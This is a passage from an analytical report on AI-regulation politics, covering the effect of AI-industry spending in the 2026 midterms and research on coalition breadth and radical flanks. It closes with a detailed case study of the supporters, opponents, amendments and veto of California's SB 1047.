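Gage names four Democrats and five Republicans supported by Public First. All four Democrats won, but the only Republican who won was Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. She concludes that the bet on Republicans who share populist worries about technology companies "did not pay off this year". A safety advocate might take this as a reason to give up on the right and join the ethics camp.

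But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four out of five Democrats and one out of five Republicans won in competitive districts. A group that backed five candidates from each party would expect four winning Democrats and one winning Republican, even if its money and its position on AI made no difference. That is close to the record on Gage's list.

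The wave had causes unrelated to AI regulation. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. To find out whether support for AI regulation helped or hurt Republicans, a researcher would need to compare those Public First backed with similar Republicans in similar districts who had no such backing. Even that comparison could mislead, because the groups chose candidates partly for their chances of winning. Leading the Future, for example, reported that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed had won, but many of them held safe seats.

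The same problem affects the populists' perfect record. Both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their 11 victories were over ten candidates, nine of them Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, and a Democratic wave can't explain his defeat. In another unusual contest, in Florida, Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won. Party may have mattered more than AI there, but one district isn't enough to prove it.

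The two largest networks were also most active earlier in the year, including in the New York primary that Alex Bores lost. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an Intercept analysis of federal filings, published shortly before the election, which found that the two networks had put $50.7 million into primaries and only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. They therefore spent little in most of the districts that changed hands.

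It is also unclear how many votes AI decided. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reported that 56% of voters in exit polls called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. But in an October poll cited by the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation, under 1% called AI the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Both can be true, since a voter can have several major concerns and still vote on the price of food. Voters who gave AI great weight were more likely to choose Democrats in the key races Cato examined, but this may be because committed Democrats were more willing to say that AI mattered.

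Some Republican professionals concluded that their party's message had failed. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), the lobbyist Greta Joynes said that the slogan "beat China" hadn't resonated where the party needed it to. If more Republicans agree with her, safety advocates may find them easier to recruit than before the election, whatever the ethics camp does.

Safety advocates will still need allies on the right. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, told NDTV Profit that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He represents an industry network that gains from delay, but he is right about any ordinary bill that opponents try to block. Audits for racial bias would be more likely than protections for children to lose a sponsor the last few Republican votes, so both camps might do better to campaign for those audits in a separate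 bill.

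## Do diverse coalitions win more often in politics?

Political scientists have compared broad and narrow coalitions across thousands of bills, mostly from years when legislatures hardly discussed AI. They tend to find that a bill benefits more from having varied supporters than from having many. But their best evidence is about which bills committees take up. They know less about which bills pass, and very little about whether bills are weakened during the legislative process.

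### Getting a committee to take up a bill

Most bills in Congress die in committee, because a committee has time for only a few of those it receives. In *Prioritized Interests*, Lorenz (2017) studied which bills get that time, using 4,757 bills from 2005 to 2014 for which MapLight, a non-profit, had recorded the organisations publicly for and against. For each bill, he counted the different industries and causes among the supporters and subtracted the number among the opponents. Twenty commercial banks supporting a bill would add one to this score, while a bank, a church and a hospital would add three. He checked whether the committee had marked up the bill (debated and amended it) or sent it to the full chamber.

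Bills with more varied support were more likely to receive committee action. Going from one standard deviation below the average variety score to one above it raised the predicted chance of action by 9.3%, which seems to mean percentage points. The same increase in the number of supporting organisations, relative to opponents, lowered the chance by 10.8%, and campaign contributions made no clear difference. The negative effect of size may not be real, since Lorenz's later journal article reported little association between size and committee action.

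His estimates also suggest that when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, adding a supporter from an interest already represented lowers the odds of committee action by about 1%, while adding one from a new interest raises them by about 2%. Adding ten new interests would raise the odds by about 23%. So a bill on frontier audits with this kind of lead and ten safety groups behind it would benefit slightly from adding a nurses' union, but not from adding another safety group.

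In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explains that committee chairs don't want to waste time on bills that will fail later. Support from varied groups suggests that a bill can survive, because those groups have ties to many legislators' districts. This evidence matters more when different parties control Congress and the White House, as they will from January 2027. Lorenz found a stronger association between varied support and committee consideration in such periods.

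In *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024) found something similar in California. They studied 1,914 Assembly bills from 2001 to 2020 on sectors that climate change affects. About 60% of the bills got through committee. Groups that can't afford lobbyists can write to the committee, whose staff list them in the bill's official analysis. Cohen and colleagues sorted the letter-writers by issue and type of organisation to measure their variety. If six of ten letters come from one kind of group and the other four each come from a different kind, the "effective number" of kinds is 1 ÷ (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 2.5.

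They combined that number with a count of letters from groups that weren't major lobbyists to give each bill a score. Bills with higher scores were more likely to pass, especially when well-established organisations lobbied little or not at all. The score mixes variety with volume, so it's unclear which of the two helped. Letters may also matter less for AI bills that attract heavy lobbying.

A coalition of the two AI camps might not count as very diverse by these measures. The camps see each other as opposites, but a committee's staff might see an AI ethics institute and an AI safety institute as two non-profits worried about the same technology. If so, the unions, churches and parents' groups that each camp could bring would add more variety than joining the camps would.

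### Do partners follow success?

Groups like to back likely winners, which makes all these results hard to interpret. Suppose that half of 100 bills are popular and pass 60% of the time, the other half are unpopular and pass 20% of the time, and the variety of a bill's supporters has no effect on its chances. If 40 of the popular bills but only 10 of the unpopular ones attract a broad coalition, broad coalitions win 26 of 50 times (52%) and narrow ones 14 of 50 (28%). The broad coalitions win almost twice as often only because they back more of the popular bills.

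Lorenz adjusted for signs that a bill was already likely to advance, such as the sponsor's party, whether the sponsor sat on the committee, and the number of cosponsors. He accepted that a bill might attract more groups as it moves forward, but saw no reason it would consistently attract more kinds of group. His reasoning is less convincing for a prominent AI bill. The actors' union, for instance, sent its letter about SB 1047 when the bill was already on Governor Newsom's desk.

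The bias can also make broad coalitions look weaker than they are. Lorenz treats strong opposition as an incentive to look for diverse partners, so broad coalitions may end up with the harder fights. An experiment would avoid both biases. Researchers could show legislative staff the same bill with different lists of supporters, chosen at random, and ask whether they would put it on the agenda. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) describes a similar exercise with congressional staffers that varied a coalition's credibility rather than its breadth.

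### Getting a bill passed

Diverse coalitions can even be less likely to win than uniform ones. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions got the policy they wanted on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions succeeded significantly more often than uniform ones on issues that many groups were lobbying on, but did worse on issues that few groups were lobbying on. Junk expected this because politicians worry more about a backlash when many groups are involved, and because outside pressure gives dissimilar partners a reason to cooperate. When few groups are involved, the partners still have to work out an agreement with one another but gain little from it.

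Her cases are European, and like Lorenz, she couldn't assign coalition partners at random. But if the pattern holds in the United States, a broad coalition suits a frontier-model bill that the largest AI companies oppose. An ethics group that wants a state agency to document its software might do better alone.

Most campaigns fail anyway. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) examined a random sample of 98 issues before the federal government, not just famous fights, and found that 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy. An earlier paper from the same project, *Does Money Buy Power* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2007), describes an attempt to end a 3% federal tax on telecommunications. The attempt failed even though the telecommunications companies opposed the tax, its repeal would have saved consumers millions of dollars, and the proposal seemed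 "to have it all".

Public officials may be more useful allies than other advocacy groups. *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions* (Dodyk, 2024) reviews early research in which coalitions did no better than groups working alone, or did worse. It also reviews later research in which coalitions that included government officials tended to succeed in Congress. But officials choose which causes to support, so these coalitions may have succeeded partly because officials joined causes that were already likely to win.

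After a law passes, agencies write many of its details. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, examined joint comments on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included different types of organisation. They showed no such preference for bipartisan coalitions, although Dodyk says Dwidar's research found an advantage for partisan diversity too. Ethics and safety groups that couldn't agree on an audit bill might still gain from commenting together on what the auditors should test.

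### Keeping a bill strong

Both Lorenz and Cohen et al. would count a bill as a success even if a committee took it up and then removed its main provisions. The content of the bills may also explain part of both studies' results, because a mild bill can attract more kinds of supporters and meet less resistance.

According to Marie Hojnacki's *Interest groups' decisions to join alliances or work alone*, a group weighs how much an alliance would improve its chances against what it might lose as an organisation. For example, a small ethics group might win the hiring audits it wants through an alliance, then find that its donors credit a larger partner.

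Members of an alliance can also leave the work to others. Hojnacki argues in *Organized interests' advocacy behavior in alliances* that the wish for a good reputation can prevent this if allies can easily see what each group contributed. Contributions are easier to see in a small alliance. *Interest Group Coalitions in the States*, a survey of more than 2,000 lobbyists, found that coalitions tend to have ten members or fewer.

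Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* studies groups that lobbied for poor people in the years before the 1996 federal welfare reform. They had little money, so they pooled resources and information with very different partners and chose issue by issue when to work together. This resembles a series of issue alliances more than a single coalition. The case also shows that influence can fall well short of victory, since the 1996 law ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families, which many advocates for the poor had wanted to keep.

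Dodyk offers a mathematical model of what partners give up. Imagine two groups' ideal policies as points on a line, a distance h apart. A group gains 1 if its ideal becomes law, and loses the square of the distance between its ideal and the actual law. If the two settle on the midpoint, each is h/2 from its ideal and gains

1 − (h/2)²

minus the cost of gathering evidence. When h is 0.5, a joint victory is worth 0.94 to each group before costs. When h is 1 it is worth 0.75, when h is 1.6 only 0.36, and when h is 2 nothing.

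The groups don't always choose the midpoint. In the version of the model where they need each other's evidence to persuade a policymaker, a group that proposes an alliance to a like-minded partner gets its own ideal policy. The further apart their ideals are, the more it has to moderate its proposal to keep the partner interested. Beyond a certain distance, they can't agree on a policy and neither lobbies.

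If either group could have persuaded the policymaker alone, an alliance can do harm. Competing groups have to reveal the evidence they find, but partners can agree to hide whatever weakens their joint proposal. For example, an ethics group that discovered that a popular safety test misses dangerous behaviour would publish the result as a rival, but might not as a partner. This argument is theoretical, and Dodyk simplifies by assuming that the policymaker cares only about a policy's quality. But studies of how often coalitions win would never detect this kind of harm.

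### Does a more extreme faction help or hurt?

Movements usually include people who want more, or act more aggressively, than the rest. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines uses the title phrase for the ways radicals help or harm moderates' reputation and effectiveness. Outsiders decide who counts as radical based on how legitimate they find a group's aims, language and tactics.

Experimental results seem to conflict. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg found that radical tactics in the climate and animal-rights movements could increase support for a more moderate faction by making people identify with that faction more. But *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments in which tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property made people identify less with a movement and support its cause less. Those experiments included examples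 of animal-rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests.

Both results can be true, since a faction can become more popular while its movement as a whole loses support. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues also found that the effect varies. They gave people invented newspaper articles about protests, some of which mentioned a radical group. In an experiment with 485 people about a British university's cuts to sustainable catering, the radicals' presence raised support for the moderates. In another with 455 people about fracking in the United States, it lowered support for the radicals.

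In these experiments, activists' behavior changed people's opinions, whereas the AI camps differ mainly in what they believe and demand. Few legislators also choose a side after reading one article. Still, a campaign to halt all frontier development might make mandatory audits look moderate, as long as the public sees two separate groups. If the groups share a name and a spokesperson, that contrast disappears, and the campaign for a halt could reduce support for the audit bill.

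### When a movement depends on one party

The American movement against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan lost most of its marchers after the 2008 presidential election, whose result its supporters had welcomed. *The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (Heaney and Rojas, 2011) analysed 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at antiwar protests between January 2007 and December 2009. The largest protest drew more than 100,000 people in January 2007, but by October 2009 protests drew only hundreds, according to a newspaper report quoted by Econlib (2011). Over the same period, the share of protesters who were Democrats fell from about half to roughly a fifth.

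Barack Obama had become president in between. He kept troops in Iraq and escalated the war in Afghanistan, and Heaney says in *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011) that the movement "should have been furious". Heaney and Rojas conclude that many Democrats had joined the protests out of hostility to the Republicans and withdrew once their own party won. The alliance between peace groups and pro-Democratic organisations such as MoveOn also broke down, according to Good Authority.

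The departure of Democrats can't account for the whole collapse of the anti-war movement. If half of 100,000 protesters were Democrats, 50,000 were not. If a later protest drew 900 people and a fifth were Democrats, only 720 were not, so nearly all the non-Democrats had stopped coming too. In their book, discussed in Reason's *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Heaney and Rojas answer that the movement could no longer reach "critical mass" without the Democrats. That is plausible, but a financial crisis also began in those years, and surveys of people at protests can't show why others stayed at home.

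A movement can survive the end of a coalition. Heaney and Rojas (2008) found in *Coalition dissolution, mobilization, and network dynamics in the U.S. antiwar movement* that ties between former partners weakened when their coalition dissolved. But groups that had stayed out of the split could then act as go-betweens, and the movement's existing network limited the damage.

Interest groups now face more pressure to pick a party. The political scientist Jesse Crosson, a guest on Grossmann's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025), finds that these groups increasingly take positions outside their expertise to keep their party's side united, which may prevent them from forming the broader coalitions they need to pass laws. This gives some support to safety advocates who want their movement to stay out of unrelated causes.

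### What this predicts for an ethics–safety alliance

The research supports several predictions about AI bills. None is certain, but the record of actual campaigns could count against each of them.

- An alliance of the two camps alone should help a bill less than one that also brings in unions, parents' groups or businesses. A bill that advanced mainly because AI researchers from both camps supported it would count against this.
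- Breadth should help most with prominent, contested bills, and more with getting them considered than with keeping them strong. If broad coalitions regularly get their bills signed with the toughest clauses intact, this prediction is too pessimistic.
- If breadth causes success, partners should join before a bill looks likely to pass. If most join afterwards, their support is poor evidence that the coalition worked.
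- Alliances should last longer when partners want similar provisions, or can leave each other's provisions alone. Two camps that need opposite wording in the same clause should weaken the clause or split.
- Groups that want much more than a bill offers should help it more from outside the coalition than from inside. If legislators treat the outsiders' demands as the bill's hidden purpose, the outsiders will hurt it anyway.
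- Campaigners who joined mainly to oppose President Trump should become less active as Democrats gain power, even if Congress passes no AI law. The Democratic victories of November 2026 will begin to test this, although Trump remains in office.

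## Who stood for and against California's SB 1047?

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risk, in September 2024. The bill is an early test of these predictions because many of its supporters came from outside the AI safety camp, including a progressive economic group, a large union, actors and women's organisations. The largest AI companies opposed it, along with business associations, many academics and at least nine Democrats in Congress. The legislature's lists of supporters and opponents include none of the best-known AI ethics organisations, so we can't tell from the bill what a full alliance of the two camps would have achieved.

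### What the bill would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. By June it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that number, so Wiener was writing rules for models that didn't exist yet.

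The bill's purpose was to prevent "critical harms". The June version listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or the same amount of damage, from a model that acts on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it
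- other harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

Hiring software that turned away thousands of qualified women would cause none of these.

Before training a covered model, a company would have to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol listing its planned tests. After training, the company would have to run those tests, and it couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. It would have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Employees could report violations to the state's attorney general, and the company couldn't punish them for doing so. Cloud providers would have to check the identity of any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model.

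The attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. The penalty was up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A court could also order a shutdown or award damages to victims, but only if there was actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The CalCompute bargain

In California, a bill's sponsors are the outside organisations that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. The last is the California arm of the progressive non-profit behind CalCompute, the bill's proposed public computing cluster.

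Economic Security California Action saw AI mainly as a problem of market concentration. In a statement quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), it argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and could give some competitors better prices than others. To illustrate the gap in resources, the committee cited a Washington Post report that Meta was planning to acquire 350,000 specialised chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68.

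The bill offered two remedies. Developers of covered models and operators of large computing clusters would have to publish their prices and treat customers equally, and CalCompute would give start-ups, researchers and community groups computing power they couldn't afford on the open market.

Neither side of this bargain had to change the other's clauses. CalCompute's first listed task was to study how to deploy large AI models safely, so safety researchers could expect to use it too. CalCompute was also a cheap concession, because the bill told the state's Department of Technology to hire consultants and draw up a plan, but left the funding to future budgets and private donations.

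The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill in April, objected to the donations. It warned that they would probably come from the large technology companies the bill was meant to regulate, which could then gain influence over the project. Ethics advocates often make this complaint about AI safety, but in this case a safety group made it about a clause that a progressive partner had introduced.

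The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, praised CalCompute but still opposed the bill. The cluster brought in one committed ally but didn't reduce the industry's opposition. It also did little for most of the people whom AI ethics advocates want to protect. The bill prohibited discrimination only in the pricing of models and computing power and in access to them.

### How the supporters assembled

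The Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters for its hearing on 2 April has 41 names, including the three sponsors. Most are AI safety organisations, student groups, small technology companies and investors. They include Redwood Research and safety groups from Harvard and MIT. The committee's summary mentions support from "labor organizations", but the list has only one, a district council of the Iron Workers. The list also includes a California branch of Indivisible, a progressive grassroots network.

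By the Assembly committee's hearing in June, the list of supporters had 39 names, three of them new: the state council of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU California), the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. Five earlier supporters were missing, including the Iron Workers and the Future of Life Institute. They may have withdrawn their support or just not written to the second committee.

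Scientists gave the bill much of its prestige. Senator Wiener's office announced the Assembly's approval with endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Bengio published an opinion piece in Fortune the same day. Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig also supported the bill.

Some current and former employees of the AI companies also supported the bill. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to be more open about risks. The letter listed inequality, manipulation and human extinction among the dangers of AI. It was addressed to the companies, but the Assembly committee opened its analysis of the bill with a long passage from it and presented the bill as a way to strengthen the companies'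 obligations. Former OpenAI employees Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders backed the bill, as did Jan Leike, who had led safety research there. Elon Musk also backed it, though his support was unlikely to reassure ethics advocates who already distrusted his role in the pause letter.

The bill drew its broadest support after the legislature had passed it. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups, Fund Her and the National Organization for Women, wrote to Newsom in support. More than 120 people from Hollywood, including Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and J. J. Abrams, signed a supporting statement. Because the National Organization for Women is usually known as NOW, its support can be mistaken for that of the AI Now Institute, an unrelated organisation.

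### Where the AI ethics organisations stood

Neither committee listed the AI Now Institute, DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society as a supporter or opponent. No other prominent AI ethics research organisation registered opposition in April or June.

The closest thing to support from the ethics side came from groups with overlapping interests. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems, including for bias and privacy, was listed as a supporter in April but not in June. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, which both defend civil liberties, registered in June as "support if amended". The committee recorded their position but not the changes they wanted.

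The Assembly committee quoted the principles of TechEquity, a group that wants technology to benefit everyone equally. Under those principles, people affected by AI should have a say in how it shapes their access to jobs, housing and health care. The committee also quoted at length from the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, including the passages on discrimination and surveillance. None of these ideas from the ethics camp became part of the bill, and TechEquity isn't on the list of supporters or the list of opponents.

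These lists cover organisations, so readers can learn little from them about individual scholars. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini did not become known for supporting or opposing SB 1047.

Why the ethics organisations stayed out is a matter of guesswork, because neither committee's summary of positions quotes them. The format of the hearings didn't help. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024), each side had two witnesses with two minutes each, and everyone else could give only a name, an affiliation and a position. Several explanations are plausible:

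- The bill did nothing about the harms these organisations study, so they had little to gain from it.
- They may have rejected its premise. An organisation that considers extinction warnings a form of advertising would find it awkward to endorse a bill built on them.
- They may have lacked the means. American charities can do only a limited amount of lobbying, and two of the three sponsors worked through separate organisations set up for political campaigns. Most of the well-known ethics institutes are also based outside California.
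- Anyone who wanted to fight discrimination in California that year had another bill to support.

That other bill was AB 2930. Consumer Watchdog, a California advocacy group, reported that it would make companies show that their automated decision systems were not discriminatory, and would let the state's Civil Rights Department investigate complaints. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who wrote it, also chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 1047 in June. Her committee called SB 1047's requirements "the bare minimum" and strengthened several of them, and she voted for the bill. So a legislator working on algorithmic discrimination helped the safety camp's bill, while the research organisations that study discrimination were absent.

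This is close to the least demanding form of cooperation, in which each camp pursues its own bill and leaves the other's alone, but there is no evidence that the two camps had agreed to it. The ethics organisations' silence isn't tacit support for SB 1047, nor is it evidence that they would have refused to support a bill that also covered hiring or housing.

### Who opposed it

The opposition began with trade associations. Nine were listed as opponents in April, including the California Chamber of Commerce and groups for manufacturers, advertisers and software companies. By June there were 19, plus two that opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it. The new opponents included associations of fuel retailers, land title companies and firms that supply traffic barricades. None of these businesses was likely to spend $100 million on training a model, but the Chamber was writing on behalf of a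 coalition, and signing a joint letter takes little effort.

The Chamber argued that developers could be punished for failing to foresee what others would do with their models. It also objected that the bill regulated AI technology "as opposed to its high-risk applications". Ethics advocates commonly prefer rules on how people use AI, and the Chamber used a version of that preference to argue against rules on frontier models.

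OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the bill's fierce opponents, along with venture capital firms, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*. OpenAI wrote in August that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California if the bill passed, according to Fortune (2024). The Chamber of Progress, however, claimed that the bill would protect the largest companies by making it harder for others to build competing models.

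Academics joined the opposition at about the same time. CalChamber (2024) reported that AI researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had written against the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticised it in Fortune. Other opponents included Andrew Ng, Jeremy Howard and Yann LeCun, who all favour openly released models.

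Their concern about open models had a technical basis. After a developer releases a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it, or train it further on new data. The June version of the bill kept the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy until someone had used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations to alter it, nearly a third of the 10²⁶ that made a model subject to the bill. Far less fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. The Assembly committee cited a leaked and possibly unreliable estimate that GPT-4 had trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and OpenAI's advice that fine-tuning starts to have an effect at around 200,000. That is one new token for every 65 million in the original training. The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much alteration by others.

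The committee's amendments removed one of the open-source community's fears by making clear that a developer had to be able to shut down only the copies under its own control. Nobody would have to build a permanent off switch into a model that other people had downloaded. Academics and open-source developers could still reasonably fear that companies would stop releasing models if they remained liable for what strangers did to the models. Safety advocates saw the danger of harmful modifications as a reason for caution before release.

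Most of the politicians who opposed the bill were people a Democratic governor would be expected to listen to. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote against it in August. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, as did Ro Khanna, Anna Eshoo and five other California Democrats in Congress.

### How the bill changed

Committees and Wiener himself rewrote the bill several times. The table compares the versions of April and June with the one that reached Newsom.

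| Provision | April | June | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, or fine-tuning that cost over $10 million |
| Safety standard | Rule out hazardous capabilities, or add safeguards | "Reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent such a risk |
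| Audits | As appropriate | By an accredited auditor, from 2028 | Every year, from 2026 |
| State supervision | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board, without the division |
| CalCompute | In the Department of Technology | In the Department of Technology | At the University of California |

The June amendments mostly made the bill stricter. Until then, a developer could avoid most duties by certifying, before training, that its model would have no dangerous abilities. The Chamber of Commerce complained that this was impossible because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Bauer-Kahan's committee agreed that the exemption made little sense and removed it, which left every developer of a covered model with duties. The committee also required outside audits and closed a loophole that would have let a company avoid the rules by copying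 its model to different hardware.

The August amendments mostly eased the bill's demands on developers. On 15 August Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division, the agency that would have overseen developers, and the threat of prosecution for perjury for false statements about safety. He also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law. Suppose a company runs every test a careful developer would run, and a terrorist still uses its model in an attack. Under "reasonable care", a court would look at what the company did, while "reasonable assurance" could be read as a promise about the result. Critics still found the new standard too demanding, and supporters answered that existing law already held AI developers to it.

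Wiener made these changes after criticism from the technology industry, though he told reporters that he hadn't conceded everything it wanted. The changes gave ethics organisations no new reason to join. The Frontier Model Division was the part of the bill most concerned with independent oversight, and it was removed before the actors and women's groups wrote to Newsom. These groups were therefore asking him to sign a bill they had played no visible part in negotiating.

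### The votes and the public

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* records votes of 8–0 in one Assembly committee in June and 9–1 in another in July. But the official record of the June vote, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Committee Rollcalls* (2024), shows that the Republicans Joe Patterson, Diane Dixon and Josh Hoover were among the members who didn't vote.

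The full Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on 28 August, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the 48 members in favour by name. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the vote as 41–9, which was probably an early count. Forty-one is the smallest majority of the Assembly's 80 seats, so reporters could have announced the bill's passage once it reached that number. The Senate approved the amended bill 30–9 the next day.

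The vote was close by the Assembly's standards. The *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) for the same day records many other bills that passed with more than 70 votes and no opposition. A few Republicans supported SB 1047, including Devon Mathis, who said that "Big Tech" should have to follow at least some rules and worried about attacks on power grids and water systems.

Supporters also claimed to have the public behind them, as in the title of Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). But few voters can have known the details of such a technical bill, so their answers to a poll would depend heavily on the question. Most people will probably say yes if asked whether companies should test very powerful AI for the ability to cause disasters, but fewer will if the question mentions a new state agency, large penalties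 and the risk that companies will leave California. Anyone polled before 15 August was also judging a version of the bill that still created the Frontier Model Division. And people who support safety tests in a poll may never base their vote for governor on them.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that California should act before a catastrophe and that it might have to act without Congress. His two main objections were that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and that it took no account of whether people used a model for high-risk purposes. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security".

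The first objection has some force. The June version let regulators adjust the number of operations from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold, so a dangerous model that cost $20 million would have remained outside the law. That is a reason to cover more models, though, and the veto left the large ones uncovered too.

The second objection is weaker as a criticism of what the bill did. The bill placed duties on the company that trained the model, and those duties concerned mass casualties and enormous damage. Wiener had told the Senate committee that businesses that only used such models would have no new duties. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would not have had to test it.

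Wiener replied that Newsom's veto message criticised the bill both for doing too little and for doing too much, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. The two objections are consistent if Newsom wanted a law based on risk, with no fixed size threshold. But such a law would have applied to far more companies, and SB 1047's opponents might not have preferred it.

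Newsom also noted that he had signed more than a dozen bills in the previous 30 days on "specific, known risks" of AI. For some ethics advocates, those bills were a better result than SB 1047 could have given them. He then asked a group of experts, including Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, to help design new safeguards. Their work led to SB 53, a milder law that Wiener wrote the following year.

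The sponsors of SB 1047 remained allied after the veto. In their joint statement, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action promised to keep working on AI safety legislation. Economic Security California Action also published its own statement, with the accountability of large technology companies in the title and CalCompute directly below. It could keep its own message because the three groups had joined for one bill without merging their campaigns.

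### Did the breadth of support matter?

The timing of the votes gives little support to the idea that a broad coalition helped the bill pass. The Senate voted 32–1 for it in May, when its public supporters were mostly AI safety groups and small technology companies. By the end of August the bill was weaker and a large union, SEIU California, supported it, yet the number of senators against it had risen from one to nine. The union may have prevented a worse result in the Assembly, where unions have close ties to many Democrats, but the votes alone can't show this.

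The bill also doesn't fit Lorenz's findings about Congress very well. Dozens of AI safety groups and start-ups would add only a few points to its variety score, while the insurers, manufacturers, fuel retailers, advertisers and others on the June list of opponents would subtract many. The score might well have been negative, yet the bill passed every committee. In a legislature with a large Democratic majority, a respected author and a sympathetic committee chair may have mattered more.

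Another reading is that the campaign broadened too late. Actors and women's groups joined when only Newsom's decision remained. If they and ethics organisations had joined in the spring, they could have lobbied legislators, defended the Frontier Model Division or asked for provisions of their own. But those provisions might have created new opponents. Newsom also had the late arrivals' letters before he vetoed the bill, so their timing can explain why they had little influence on its text but not why he vetoed it.

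The remaining possibility is that opponents close to the governor decided the outcome. This is plausible because a veto requires persuading only one person. Newsom and Pelosi both built their careers in San Francisco, and opposition from her and her colleagues in Congress made a veto easier to defend within his own party. His second objection closely resembled the one the Chamber of Commerce had made in June, and he began his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Research on lobbying also suggests that coalitions do better when they include public officials, and the bill's opponents included several prominent ones.

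None of this proves that Newsom's allies changed his mind. He may have agreed with them from the start, since politicians often share the opinions of the people around them. Meeting records or staff accounts would be better evidence than the similarity between his arguments and theirs. But unlike the other two readings, this one explains how the bill could pass both houses comfortably and still fail.

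The legislature could have overridden the governor's veto with two-thirds of each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. The bill had 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, six too few. Overrides are extremely rare in California, and some Democrats who voted for the bill would surely not have defied their own governor over it. But if broader support could have saved SB 1047, it would have been by winning those six Assembly votes before the end of August, and most of the new supporters had not spoken up by then.

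## What did California's later AI laws show?

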